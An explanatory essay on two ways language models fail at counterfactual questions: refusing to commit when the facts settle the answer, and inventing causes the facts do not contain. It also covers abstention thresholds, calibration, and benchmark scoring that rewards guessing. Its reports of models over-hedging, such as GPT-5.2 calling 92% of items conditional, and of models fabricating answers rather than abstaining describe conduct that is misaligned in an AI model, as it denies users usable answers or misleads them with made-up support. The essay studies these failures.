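# Paralysis and hallucination: two ways language models fail on uncertain counterfactual questions

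## What makes a counterfactual question uncertain

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if some past fact had been different. Would the patient have lived if her doctor had given her the drug? Would the firm have kept its customers if it had not raised its prices? The "if" part, which logicians call the antecedent, is false, so whoever answers has to reason about events that never happened. People do this routinely, and some institutions depend on it. Pearl (2018) points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that a civil court blames a defendant for an injury if the injury would probably not have happened but for the defendant's actions.

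Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer such questions too, and they fail in two seemingly opposite ways. Sometimes a model won't commit to an answer even though the facts settle it. At other times it supports its answer with a cause that the facts don't contain. Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) called the first failure paralysis and the second hallucination in *CausalT5k*, a set of 5,147 test cases from Edward Chang's group at Stanford. To apply either term, someone must be able to tell whether the facts settle a counterfactual, which is harder than it sounds.

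### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Association questions are about what we can learn about one thing by observing another, such as what we can learn about a disease from a symptom. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. Intervention questions are about what will happen if someone acts, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone sets X to x from outside rather than observing that value. Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have turned out under given conditions. For example, if I took an aspirin and my headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin? Pearl writes this as P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been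 x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

Knowledge at a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy is enough to answer questions at lower levels, but the reverse is not generally true. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that data from one level "virtually always underdetermines" what holds at the levels above it.

It is easy to shift from one level to another by accident because the wording barely changes. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did," but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) explains the difference by what we hold fixed when we evaluate each sentence. For the first, we treat Kennedy's death as a known fact and infer another killer, while for the second, we imagine history without Oswald's shot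 and leave open whether Kennedy dies.

Language models still make this mistake. *CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, tests models by asking them to rewrite short stories around a changed event. In one story, an astronomer had noticed clear skies whenever he played classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drove in silence, and clouds covered a rare comet. Asked to rewrite the story as if he had played the music, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sky was clear, though nothing in the story suggests that the music affects the weather. Leading models averaged 53.94% on the test.

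### The calculation

Suppose an alarm sounds if a guard presses a button or a timer fires. The timer fires on 20% of nights, whatever the guard does. Tonight the guard pressed the button and the alarm sounded. Would it have been silent if he had not pressed the button? Pearl's procedure for answering this has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the hidden state from what happened. The hidden matter here is whether the timer fired as well. The press was enough to set off the alarm, so the sound is no evidence about the timer, and the probability that it fired stays at 0.2.
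2. Change the antecedent. Replace the press with no press, and leave everything else, the timer included, as it was.
3. Work out the result. Without a press the alarm sounds only if the timer fired, so it would have been silent with probability 0.8.

In this case, inferring the hidden state leaves the probability that the timer fired at 0.2, but different evidence can change it. Suppose we know only that the alarm sounded, and that the guard presses on half of all nights. The alarm then sounds on 60% of nights and the timer fires on 20%, so a sounding alarm raises the probability that the timer fired to one third. The probability that the alarm would have stayed silent without a press drops to two thirds.

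The alarm example also shows why the three levels need separate treatment. If the guard ignores the timer, the probability of silence without a press is 0.8 at all three levels. The probabilities differ if he is instead a backup who waits to see whether the timer has fired and presses only if it hasn't. The logbook then shows that the alarm sounded on every night without a press, because the timer had fired, so the probability of silence is 0. If someone locks the guard out of the room, the alarm is silent whenever the timer fails, which has probability 0.8. On a night when he did press, the timer must have failed, so the alarm would certainly have been silent if he had not pressed.

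Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example, with invented numbers, that shows the same difference between observed survival rates, the effect of treating everyone, and what would have happened to untreated patients who died. In the example, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did. The treated patients survived more often because doctors had mostly prescribed the drug to people with a natural resistance to the disease. Of the untreated patients who died, the drug would have saved only about 2%.

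### When the facts settle the answer

The 0.8 depended on being given the timer's rate. If the story includes a timer but not its rate or whether it fired that night, the answer depends on a missing fact. We call such a counterfactual *underdetermined*, and we call a counterfactual *determinate* when its answer follows from the stated facts and their ordinary reading.

The definition just given depends on how a story is ordinarily read. Suppose we remove the timer, so that the story says only that a guard pressed a button and an alarm sounded. Most readers will assume that so short a story mentions everything that could have set off the alarm, and will answer that it would have been silent if the guard hadn't pressed the button. The case is therefore determinate under the definition, even though a strict reader can object that nothing rules out a timer, a faulty wire, or a second guard. If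 the definition didn't appeal to ordinary reading, hardly any counterfactual about daily life would be determinate, since one can always imagine another cause. However, somebody has to decide what the ordinary reading is, and people may differ.

CausalT5k contains almost exactly this case. Bob pressed a red button and a machine beeped. Would it have beeped if he hadn't pressed the button? Geng and colleagues say it would not have. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, answered that this was conditional and mentioned possible internal timers and secondary triggers.

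When the alarm story has no timer, a paralysed reply would be "It depends. There may have been a timer or a second switch, so one cannot say." This is over-hedging, which means answering "it depends" when the case is determinate. Another form of paralysis is fatalism, as in "Nobody can know what would have happened in a world that never existed." That reply fits every counterfactual, which is a reason to distrust it. A good reply to the alarm story is short: "Yes. The button is the only thing in the account that sets off the alarm, so without the press it would have stayed silent."

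If the timer is put back and nothing is known about whether it fired, a different reply is wrong: "It would have stayed silent, because the guard had switched the timer off for maintenance that evening." The maintenance is made up, and although it might be true, nothing in the evidence supports it. A good reply would be: "The account does not settle this. It depends on whether the timer fired that night, which the timer's log would show, and until someone checks I would not say either way." Geng and colleagues call this a Wise Refusal, a reply that names the problem, says which missing fact would resolve it, and withholds endorsement until then.

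The Wise Refusal and the over-hedged reply both mention a timer and decline to answer. A reader can tell them apart only by the story each one responds to, so cautious wording is not enough to identify paralysis.

For claims that the facts leave open CausalT5k has a third label, CONDITIONAL, beside VALID and INVALID. Geng and colleagues illustrate the need for it with three causal structures:

- **Overdetermination**, where two causes are each enough alone: two soldiers in a firing squad shoot, and the prisoner would be dead even if one of them had not.
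- **Path dependence**, where the outcome depends on the route taken: had Portland drafted Michael Jordan, whether it would have won the six championships he later won with Chicago hangs on years of coaching, injuries and team changes that never took place.
- **Mediation**, where a cause works through something in between: had a rejected applicant been a man, the firm's decision might depend on whether we keep her actual qualifications or let those change too.

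Overdetermination does not always leave a counterfactual question open. If the story says that both soldiers hit their mark, the prisoner would still have died if either one had not fired. The but-for test of causation fails in this case because it implies that neither soldier killed him. A story that doesn't say what the other soldier did may still support a good answer. In the textbook section *Counterfactual Reasoning*, the soldiers almost always obey their captain. Here too, the answer comes from inferring a hidden state. One soldier's shot is evidence that the captain gave the order, so the other soldier probably fired as well.

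### Unsettled and unknown

"The facts do not settle it" is a claim about the world, or at least about the part of it that the question describes, while "I do not know" is a claim about the speaker. Often both are true, but either can be true without the other. A clerk who cannot follow a complicated pension formula may not know what a retired colleague would have received had she worked one more year, even though the formula and her salary determine the exact amount. Someone who has read the alarm story carefully, on the other hand, may know that it leaves the timer's behaviour open, and would be reporting a finding by saying so.

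The same distinction separates the probability in an answer from the model's confidence in that answer. In the story with the 20% timer, a model can be 99% sure that the right probability for the alarm is 0.8. If it says "I am only 80% sure", it reports the alarm's uncertainty as its own, though people wouldn't notice the slip in casual conversation.

Whether the timer fired is an ordinary fact, which a log might record. But suppose that, if the guard had stayed away, someone would have thrown a die to decide whether to sound the alarm. Since nobody threw the die, it is unclear whether there is any fact about how it would have landed.

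In Pearl's models, a counterfactual always has a definite answer, even when we lack the knowledge to find it, because background variables fix every outcome. The statistician Philip Dawid objects that in many cases nothing real corresponds to these variables, and he holds that counterfactuals are then meaningless. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) accepts his objection to the variables but argues that such counterfactuals can still have well-defined probabilities.

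All of these views imply that a flat yes or no to a bare question about the unthrown die goes beyond the evidence. The views are more relevant to fatalism. It is reasonable to say "nobody could ever know" about a die that nobody threw, but not about a timer with a log.

### Why wrong answers are hard to catch

Anyone can check a model's claim that Kennedy died in 1964 by looking up the date. But nobody can look up whether the alarm would have sounded if the guard had not pressed the button, because the guard did press it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) explains that nobody directly observes the same individual's outcomes both with and without a treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of people who died untreated, whom no experimenter can revive and give the drug.

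A counterfactual question can remain uncertain even after a large experiment. Suppose that in a large drug trial, half the patients given the drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. A patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway under the first account, but not under the second. Enrolling more patients would not settle which account is right, because both predict the same recovery rates. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) treats the general case, in which a family of causal models can all fit the available observations and experiments but imply different answers to counterfactual questions.

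Counterfactuals can still be checked to some extent. Pearl notes that in linear systems an experiment that measures the average effect of an action also gives the average answer to the retrospective question, and in other settings data can at least narrow a probability to a range. Knowing the mechanism helps most. For example, a technician who opens the alarm and finds no timer or second switch has practically answered the question about the guard.

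Checking a counterfactual answer always requires a model of how things work, and this is also true in tests of counterfactual reasoning. Geng and colleagues grade replies against an answer that people and a solver derived from the story, because there is no observed outcome.

A model's confidence therefore matters, and it can be judged on calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors.

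Conversely, a model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one discriminates perfectly between them, but it is badly calibrated if half its answers are wrong. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because anyone who knows the pattern can read 95% as "wrong", whereas no relabelling can separate right answers from wrong ones if the model assigns 70% to them all.

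For counterfactuals, "right" in both definitions means agreeing with the derived answer. If the annotators treat a story as determinate when a careful reader would find it open, a model that answers "it depends" with high confidence will score as overconfident, even though the annotators made the mistake.

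## The case that hedging is often the right answer

If someone asks how a coin would have landed had anyone tossed it, "it could have gone either way" is the correct reply. Hedging is therefore paralysis only if the facts settle the question, and some philosophers think that they settle far fewer counterfactuals than most people suppose. If those philosophers are right, some of the replies that the Stanford group counts as paralysis may be accurate.

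### Nearest worlds and ties

The usual account of what makes a counterfactual true comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. It relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. Alan Hájek, who disputes this account, notes in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that philosophers agree on it to an unusual extent.

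Lewis preferred a version that compares worlds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* explains, he counted the sentence as true if some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but without C. In the example of the guard, he pressed a button and set off an alarm that had no timer. A world in which he stays away and the alarm stays silent differs little from ours. A world in which he stays away and the alarm sounds anyway differs more, because something else, such as a short circuit, would have to set it off. So if he had stayed away, the alarm would have been silent.

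Sometimes two possible worlds tie for closest to ours. If the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots, would both have been French? *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* points out that there seems to be no good reason to count a world where both are French as closer to ours than one where both are Italian, or vice versa. Lewis accepted such ties. On his account, it is false that both would have been French and also false that both would have been Italian, and the most we can say is that they might have been either.

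Stalnaker held that there is always exactly one nearest world, which commits him to conditional excluded middle, the principle that either C would have happened or C would not have happened. The principle fits the way people talk. As Todd, Rabern and Schwarz note in *Illusions of Commutativity*, "it's not the case that it would have landed heads" appears to mean the same as "it would not have landed heads". But the principle also seems to imply a fact about which country the two composers would have shared. Stalnaker avoided this by treating similarity between worlds as vague, like the boundary of the colour red. We can make "most similar" precise in several ways, and on some of them both composers are French while on others both are Italian. "Either they would both have been French or they would not" is true on all of them, but each half is true on only some, so Stalnaker called each half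 indeterminate.

Lewis and Stalnaker both imply that a speaker shouldn't assert that the untossed coin would have landed heads. But in the benchmark's terms, the claim is INVALID on Lewis's view, because it is false, and closer to CONDITIONAL on Stalnaker's.

### Can a high chance make "would" true?

In his long draft *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek goes much further than either of them. He asks us to imagine a coin that nobody ever tosses and has a one-in-a-million chance of tails. Many people would say that it would have landed heads if tossed. Suppose they are right, and a chance of 0.999999 is high enough to make "would" true. Now imagine tossing the coin 100 million times.

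1. By that rule, the first toss would land heads, the second toss would land heads, and so on for every toss.
2. If each toss would land heads, then they all would.
3. The chance of getting heads every time is 0.999999 to the power of 100 million, or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. By the same rule, then, they would not all land heads.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. Hájek resolves the contradiction by rejecting the rule rather than the inference from "each" to "all", which is valid in both Lewis's logic and Stalnaker's. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a longer run of tosses brings the contradiction back. He concludes that a "would" claim is false if there is any chance, however small, of a different outcome.

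This applies to nearly every counterfactual, because quantum mechanics seems to leave a tiny chance of a bizarre outcome almost everywhere. For example, if you had jumped, you might not have come down. Hájek thinks most counterfactuals would be false even in a world without chance, because their antecedents are not specific enough. "If I had jumped" covers a huge number of exact ways of jumping, and a few of them have strange outcomes.

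Defenders of ordinary counterfactuals have several replies to Hájek, whose argument relies partly on the claim that "it might have landed tails" and "it would have landed heads" cannot both be true. On Stalnaker's reading of "might", the first sentence means only that the speaker cannot rule out tails, which doesn't make the second sentence false. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes instead that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which nothing else explains. But he grants that nobody can observe them, so even if he is right, a speaker is no better placed to say how the coin would have landed.

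Hájek's conclusion that most counterfactuals are false supports hedging less than it seems to. If he is right, the correct label for most counterfactuals is INVALID, and "it depends" is wrong too. His argument applies to the jumper as much as to the coin, so it gives a model no reason to hedge about one and answer plainly about the other. Hájek also grants that most ordinary counterfactuals are assertable, meaning appropriate to say even though strictly false. A model that told someone "you might not have come down" would miss the point of the question.

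His argument does show that "very probably" and "would" are different claims, and that the first is often safer. Hájek (2014) quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, who holds that how confident we are in a conditional depends on how probable its consequent is, supposing its antecedent is true. On her view, someone can be almost certain of heads for the biased coin, and say so, without claiming that heads was the only possible result.

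### What a speaker leaves out

People telling a story don't list everything that was absent from it. If I tell you that Bob pressed a red button and a machine beeped, and I know that the machine also beeps on a timer, I have misled you by leaving the timer out. So when I don't mention a timer, you can reasonably assume there isn't one. The philosopher Paul Grice explained many such inferences by saying that listeners expect speakers to be as informative as the conversation requires.

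Stalnaker borrowed from Grice for a related purpose. *On Stalnaker's Indicative Conditionals* describes his "reasonable inference", which is acceptable in conversation but not logically valid. For example, a detective who hears "either the butler or the gardener did it" will conclude that if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did. On Stalnaker's account, this doesn't follow by logic alone, but people normally say "either the butler or the gardener" only when they think either could have done it. The assumption that Bob's machine has no hidden trigger is similar. It can also be cancelled, since you will drop it if I add that the machine beeps every hour.

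Larson, in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, argues that models often miss the difference between asking whether to accept a premise and asking what follows from it. When a physician says that a biopsy confirmed a skin cancer, the conversation moves on to treatment, but Larson says a model tends to go back and ask whether there was really a diagnosis. His essay is an opinion piece, not a study, and his example is easier than Bob's because the physician stated the premise outright, while nobody told the model that the button was the only trigger.

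Bob's case, which GPT-5.2 called conditional because the machine might have a timer or second trigger, shows how much can depend on this default. On Lewis's account, the answer depends on how the machine is wired. The nearest worlds without a press are silent if nothing else triggers the beep, but they contain a beep if a timer was about to go off at that moment. So the question has an answer, but a reader of the story doesn't know it, and GPT-5.2 described the situation correctly. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, concedes that the reply is "technically true" but faults it for ignoring the prompt's ordinary implication that the button is the likely cause, and says that the claim is VALID "under standard framing".

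The default works well in everyday talk, but it is less clear that it applies here. Chang describes the scenario as deliberately underdetermined and prints it with the note "No mechanism specified" in brackets. If the model saw that note, it had a reason to think that the missing mechanism mattered. A speaker who points out a gap is no longer inviting the listener to fill it in. Offering CONDITIONAL as one of three answers also suggests that some of the stories have gaps.

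A second story in the same paper makes the label harder to defend. Alice presses a button and a light turns on. Would it have turned on if she had not pressed it? The paper gives CONDITIONAL as the correct label, partly on the grounds that the reader doesn't know whether the button is the only cause. GPT-5.2 raised the same doubt about Bob's machine. A note to Alice's story adds that the timing is unspecified, and the annotators' guidelines treat it as a critical gap if the reader can't tell whether she pressed before or after the light came on. That difference could justify the CONDITIONAL label. But doubt about other causes can't count as a good reason to hedge in Alice's case and as paralysis in Bob's. Chang acknowledges that ambiguity in natural language is "inherently subjective" and that scores on open cases measure agreement with his group's guidelines.

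However, showing that one hedged reply is right doesn't justify hedging on nearly every question. GPT-5.2 answered CONDITIONAL to 92% of the 100 counterfactual items in Chang's test set, including some that the annotators had marked VALID or INVALID. To defend all of these replies, one would have to think that the annotators repeatedly misjudged what the facts settle.

One reply to Bob's case should satisfy both sides: "No, it would not have beeped, assuming that nothing else sets it off." This mentions the same gap as GPT-5.2's reply, but it also gives the person an answer to use if the ordinary assumption holds. The recommended answer to another of Chang's examples, in which someone pushes a glass off a table, is similar. It says that the push caused the fall, and the respondent may briefly add assumptions such as ordinary gravity and no hidden support.

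### A hedge with numbers in it

Bob's story contains no figures, so a careful speaker can do little more than state an assumption. A hedge can be much more informative when there are figures. Suppose 70% of patients in a large randomised trial recover with a drug and 40% recover without it. A patient in the trial took the drug and recovered. Would he have stayed ill without it?

Consider 100 treated patients. We know that 70 of them recover with the drug. Because the trial assigned treatment at random, we can also infer that about 40 of these same 100 would have recovered without it. We don't know how far the 70 and the 40 overlap. The overlap can't be more than 40, since only 40 would recover untreated. It can't be less than 10 either, because 70 and 40 add up to 110 and there are only 100 patients. The two extremes look like this:

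| What happens to the patient | Largest overlap | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with the drug | 30 | 60 |
| Recovers either way | 40 | 10 |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 30 |
| Recovers neither way | 30 | 0 |

Both columns fit the trial results exactly. Of the 70 patients who took the drug and recovered, between 30 and 60 would have stayed ill without it. So the probability that our patient would have stayed ill without the drug is between 30/70 and 60/70, or 43% to 86%.

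Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove the general result. They call the quantity the probability of necessity, or PN: the probability that y would not have happened without x, given that both did happen. Writing x′ and y′ for the absence of x and y, their bounds are:

max[0, P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y | x), P(y′ | x′)] / P(y | x)

If x is taking the drug and y is recovery, the lower bound is (0.7 − 0.4)/0.7 and the upper bound is 0.6/0.7, as in the table.

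These bounds assume exogeneity and consistency. Exogeneity means that the people who took the drug would have recovered at the same rates, with and without it, as the people who did not take it. Randomisation is meant to ensure this. If patients had chosen for themselves, healthier ones might have taken the drug, and the 40% would be a poor guide to how the treated patients would have done untreated. Consistency means that a patient who took the drug had the same outcome he would have had if someone had given it to him. The calculation also treats 70% and 40% as exact rates and assumes that we know nothing else about the patient.

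Tian and Pearl show that the bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions. One natural assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the drug never prevents a recovery. The third row of the table is then zero, only the first column remains, and the probability is exactly 43%. But whether the drug harms anyone is a medical question, and we can't answer it from these two recovery rates.

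Anyone who says flatly that the patient would have stayed ill is claiming to know which group he belongs to, and nothing in the trial shows that. But saying that nobody can know ignores a result that rules out every probability below 43% or above 86%. The range varies from trial to trial. In the drug trial described earlier, where half the patients given the drug recovered and so did half of those not given it, the same formula gives a range from 0 to 100%, so the complete answer is that we can't tell from the trial.

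A civil court may need to know only whether the probability is above a half. For the patient in the 70/40 trial, the range includes values on both sides of a half, so the evidence doesn't settle the matter. If only 30% had recovered without the drug, the range would run from 57% to 100%. The court could then answer its question without knowing the exact probability, and "it depends" would be over-hedging. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether an exposure at least doubles the risk. This test works because, without confounding, the lower bound exceeds a half whenever the rate with the exposure is more than twice the rate without it.

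More information about the patient can narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter bounds by using measurements of other characteristics. Suppose that half the patients in the 70/40 trial carry a certain blood marker. Among those with the marker, 90% recover with the drug and 20% without it. Among the rest, 50% recover with the drug and 60% without it. The overall rates are still 70% and 40%. But for a treated patient with the marker who recovered, the probability that he would have stayed ill without the drug is between 78% and 89%. For a treated patient without the marker who recovered, it is between 0 and 80%. Even if nobody has tested the patient for the marker, combining the two groups raises the lower end of his range from 43% to 50%. The drug also lowers the recovery rate among patients without the marker, so it must harm some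 of them, and the assumption of monotonicity fails.

### Telling a warranted hedge from an empty one

The marker example suggests that a person or model that hedges should name the missing fact, say what follows from each possible value, and give a probability or a range where one exists. A good reply about the patient would be: "It depends partly on whether he carries the marker. If he does, there is a 78% to 89% chance that he would have stayed ill without the drug. If he doesn't, the chance could be anything up to 80%. Without a blood test, I can only say that it is between 50% and 86%."

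Wise Refusal is similar but doesn't go as far. It requires a model to classify the threat to a claim, ask for the missing information, and refuse to endorse the claim until someone supplies it. Geng and colleagues wrote these conditions for claims about interventions, such as the claim that a drug causes deaths, where the threat might be that doctors give it to the sickest patients. Asking for the missing information is the same as naming the missing fact. Classifying the threat matters less for a counterfactual, since someone who doesn't know the technical name for a second sufficient cause can still explain that a timer may have fired.

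Nobody will ever find out what would have happened to the treated patient without the drug, so a model required to refuse until it has that information would never answer. It can decline to say "he would have stayed ill" and still report the range. Chang's description of Wise Refusal is closer to the test here because it calls for conditional answers under plausible ways of filling the gap, although neither version of the requirement calls for a probability.

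GPT-5.2's reply about the red button did fairly well on the first two parts of the test. It named the missing fact, said what might follow from it, and mentioned a wiring diagram, which would settle the question. It didn't say how likely a second trigger was. An exact figure wasn't possible, but most people who see a machine beep when someone presses its button will think the button probably caused the beep, and the model could have said "probably". The test alone is not enough to decide whether to hedge, because a fluent model can think of a hidden trigger for almost any story. One also has to judge whether that possibility is serious or one that an ordinary listener would rightly ignore.

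"More research is needed" fails both standards. Geng and colleagues reject it as generic unless it identifies the threat to the claim and explains what evidence would resolve that threat. It also leaves out everything the test for a warranted hedge requires: the missing fact, what would follow from each of its values, and the range the existing trial already supports. For the treated patient, it could even lead people to do the wrong research. A larger trial of the same kind would leave the range about as wide, while testing patients for the marker would narrow it.

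## The case that both failures come from one threshold

Paralysis and hallucination may both come from one badly set threshold, which would be a simpler explanation than two separate faults. Suppose a model has some confidence in its best answer to each question, and gives that answer only if its confidence passes a threshold. How high the threshold should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If it is too high, the model answers "it depends" about Bob's beeping machine, even though it rates the button as the probable cause of the beep. If it is too low, the model answers when it has little evidence, and it may make up a reason, such as the guard having switched off the alarm's timer.

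### When an answer is worth giving

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring rule that makes the right threshold explicit. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where the examiner picks t between 0 and 1.

Write c for the model's confidence, and suppose the model is well calibrated, so that c is also its chance of being right. If it answers, it gains 1 point with probability c and loses t/(1 − t) points with probability 1 − c. Its expected score is:

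c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if this expression is above 0. Multiplying it by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. Answering is therefore better only when c is greater than t.

Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answer. If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 and the model should answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), so the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and the model should say "I don't know". The model has the same information in both cases, but saying "I don't know" would be overcautious at the lower penalty.

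### Why a guess pays on most tests

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This sets t to 0, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Suppose two models are asked for the birthdays of 365 people they know nothing about. The model that guesses every time will get about one right and 364 wrong, and will outscore the model that always says it doesn't know.

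Kalai and colleagues checked how ten widely used benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine give it no credit, including Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions) and SWE-bench (which tests whether models can fix software). The exception is WildBench, where a model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with some invented facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers keep selecting models that guess because they choose between models partly by these scores.

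This survey establishes the incentive, but it doesn't measure how strongly the incentive shapes any particular model. Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, and such tests rank OpenAI's models. The incentive may also explain why models make things up, but not why GPT-5.2 answered CONDITIONAL to 92% of the counterfactual items in Chang's set.

### Moving the threshold in one model

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models answered the questions first with no mention of scoring, and then with an instruction that only right answers count, so they should guess if unsure.

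| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes almost four times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.1 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

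The change in GPT-5-mini is some of the best evidence for the threshold view. Adding one sentence to the prompt turned it from a model that mostly declined to answer into one that was mostly wrong. Its right answers rose by less than 6 percentage points, while its errors rose by almost 56. So only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction. GPT-5-mini had therefore been declining the right questions, at least on average, and its refusals on SimpleQA weren't paralysis.

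### What a stricter threshold costs

A threshold can only sort answers as well as the model's confidence does. Imagine two models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their confidence is distributed differently:

- **The blurred model** is 70% confident in 40 answers, 60% confident in 20, and 50% confident in the other 40.
- **The sharp model** is 90% confident in 60 answers and 15% confident in the other 40.

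The table shows how many right and wrong answers each model gives as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Blurred: right | Blurred: wrong | Sharp: right | Sharp: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 20 | 54 | 6 |
| 0.65 | 28 | 12 | 54 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 6 |

The sharp model can avoid 34 errors while losing 6 right answers, but the blurred model has no good threshold. At 0.65, it loses more than half of its right answers, and 30% of the answers it still gives are wrong. At 0.75, it answers no questions.

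Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that real models can't withhold most of their wrong answers without also discarding many right ones, because their confidence doesn't separate the two well enough. They measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its errors to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its right answers. Published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, and even at 0.85 the model would have to discard about 28% of its right answers. That share falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95.

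The Nature paper shows a similar trade-off in real models. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to four leading models and tried a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The rates below follow from their reported scores, to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
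|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed many more errors than right answers, but it always removed some right answers too. The four models differed widely in how often they abstained. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions, while Gemini 3 Pro declined almost none. All four date from the second half of 2025, and newer models may abstain more or less often.

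Weak discrimination also explains how a model with one threshold can show both failures at once. At a threshold of 0.65, the blurred model withholds 32 right answers and gives 12 wrong ones. So a model can over-hedge on some questions and fabricate on others without the failures having separate causes. One threshold could also produce opposite errors on two kinds of question if the model is overconfident about one kind and underconfident about the other.

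### Do models change their threshold when the stakes change?

If a threshold on confidence decides whether a model answers, a sensible model should raise that threshold when the penalty for errors is larger. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built RiskEval to test whether models do this. They gave ten models school maths problems, graduate-level science questions and items from Humanity's Last Exam. Each prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100 points. The models also had to state their confidence.

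At a penalty of 10, a model following the rule should answer only when its confidence is above 10/11, or about 91%. At a penalty of 100, the threshold is 99%. But the models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, and it followed the rule, given its own stated confidence, only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

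Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, replacing each model's decision with the one its stated confidence implied. This raised every model's score, but on Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, every score remained below 0, the score for never answering. The improvement there shows that the models had answered far too often, but not that their stated confidence could pick out the questions worth answering.

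The results from Kalai and colleagues suggest the opposite. They told four models how much credit abstaining would earn, and in all but one case the models abstained more as that credit rose. They still didn't abstain enough. All four scored below 0 when the penalties were equivalent to 3 or 9 points per error.

Several differences between the studies might explain the disagreement:

- RiskEval's prompt told models to "provide your best answer", which works against abstaining.
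- It stated the penalty but never the threshold, so a model had to work out for itself that a penalty of 10 calls for 91% confidence.
- Its questions mostly require reasoning, whereas SimpleQA asks for facts that a model either remembers or doesn't.
- Most of its models were smaller or cheaper than the four in the Nature study.

GPT-5-mini took part in both groups' experiments and declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, so it is clearly able to abstain.

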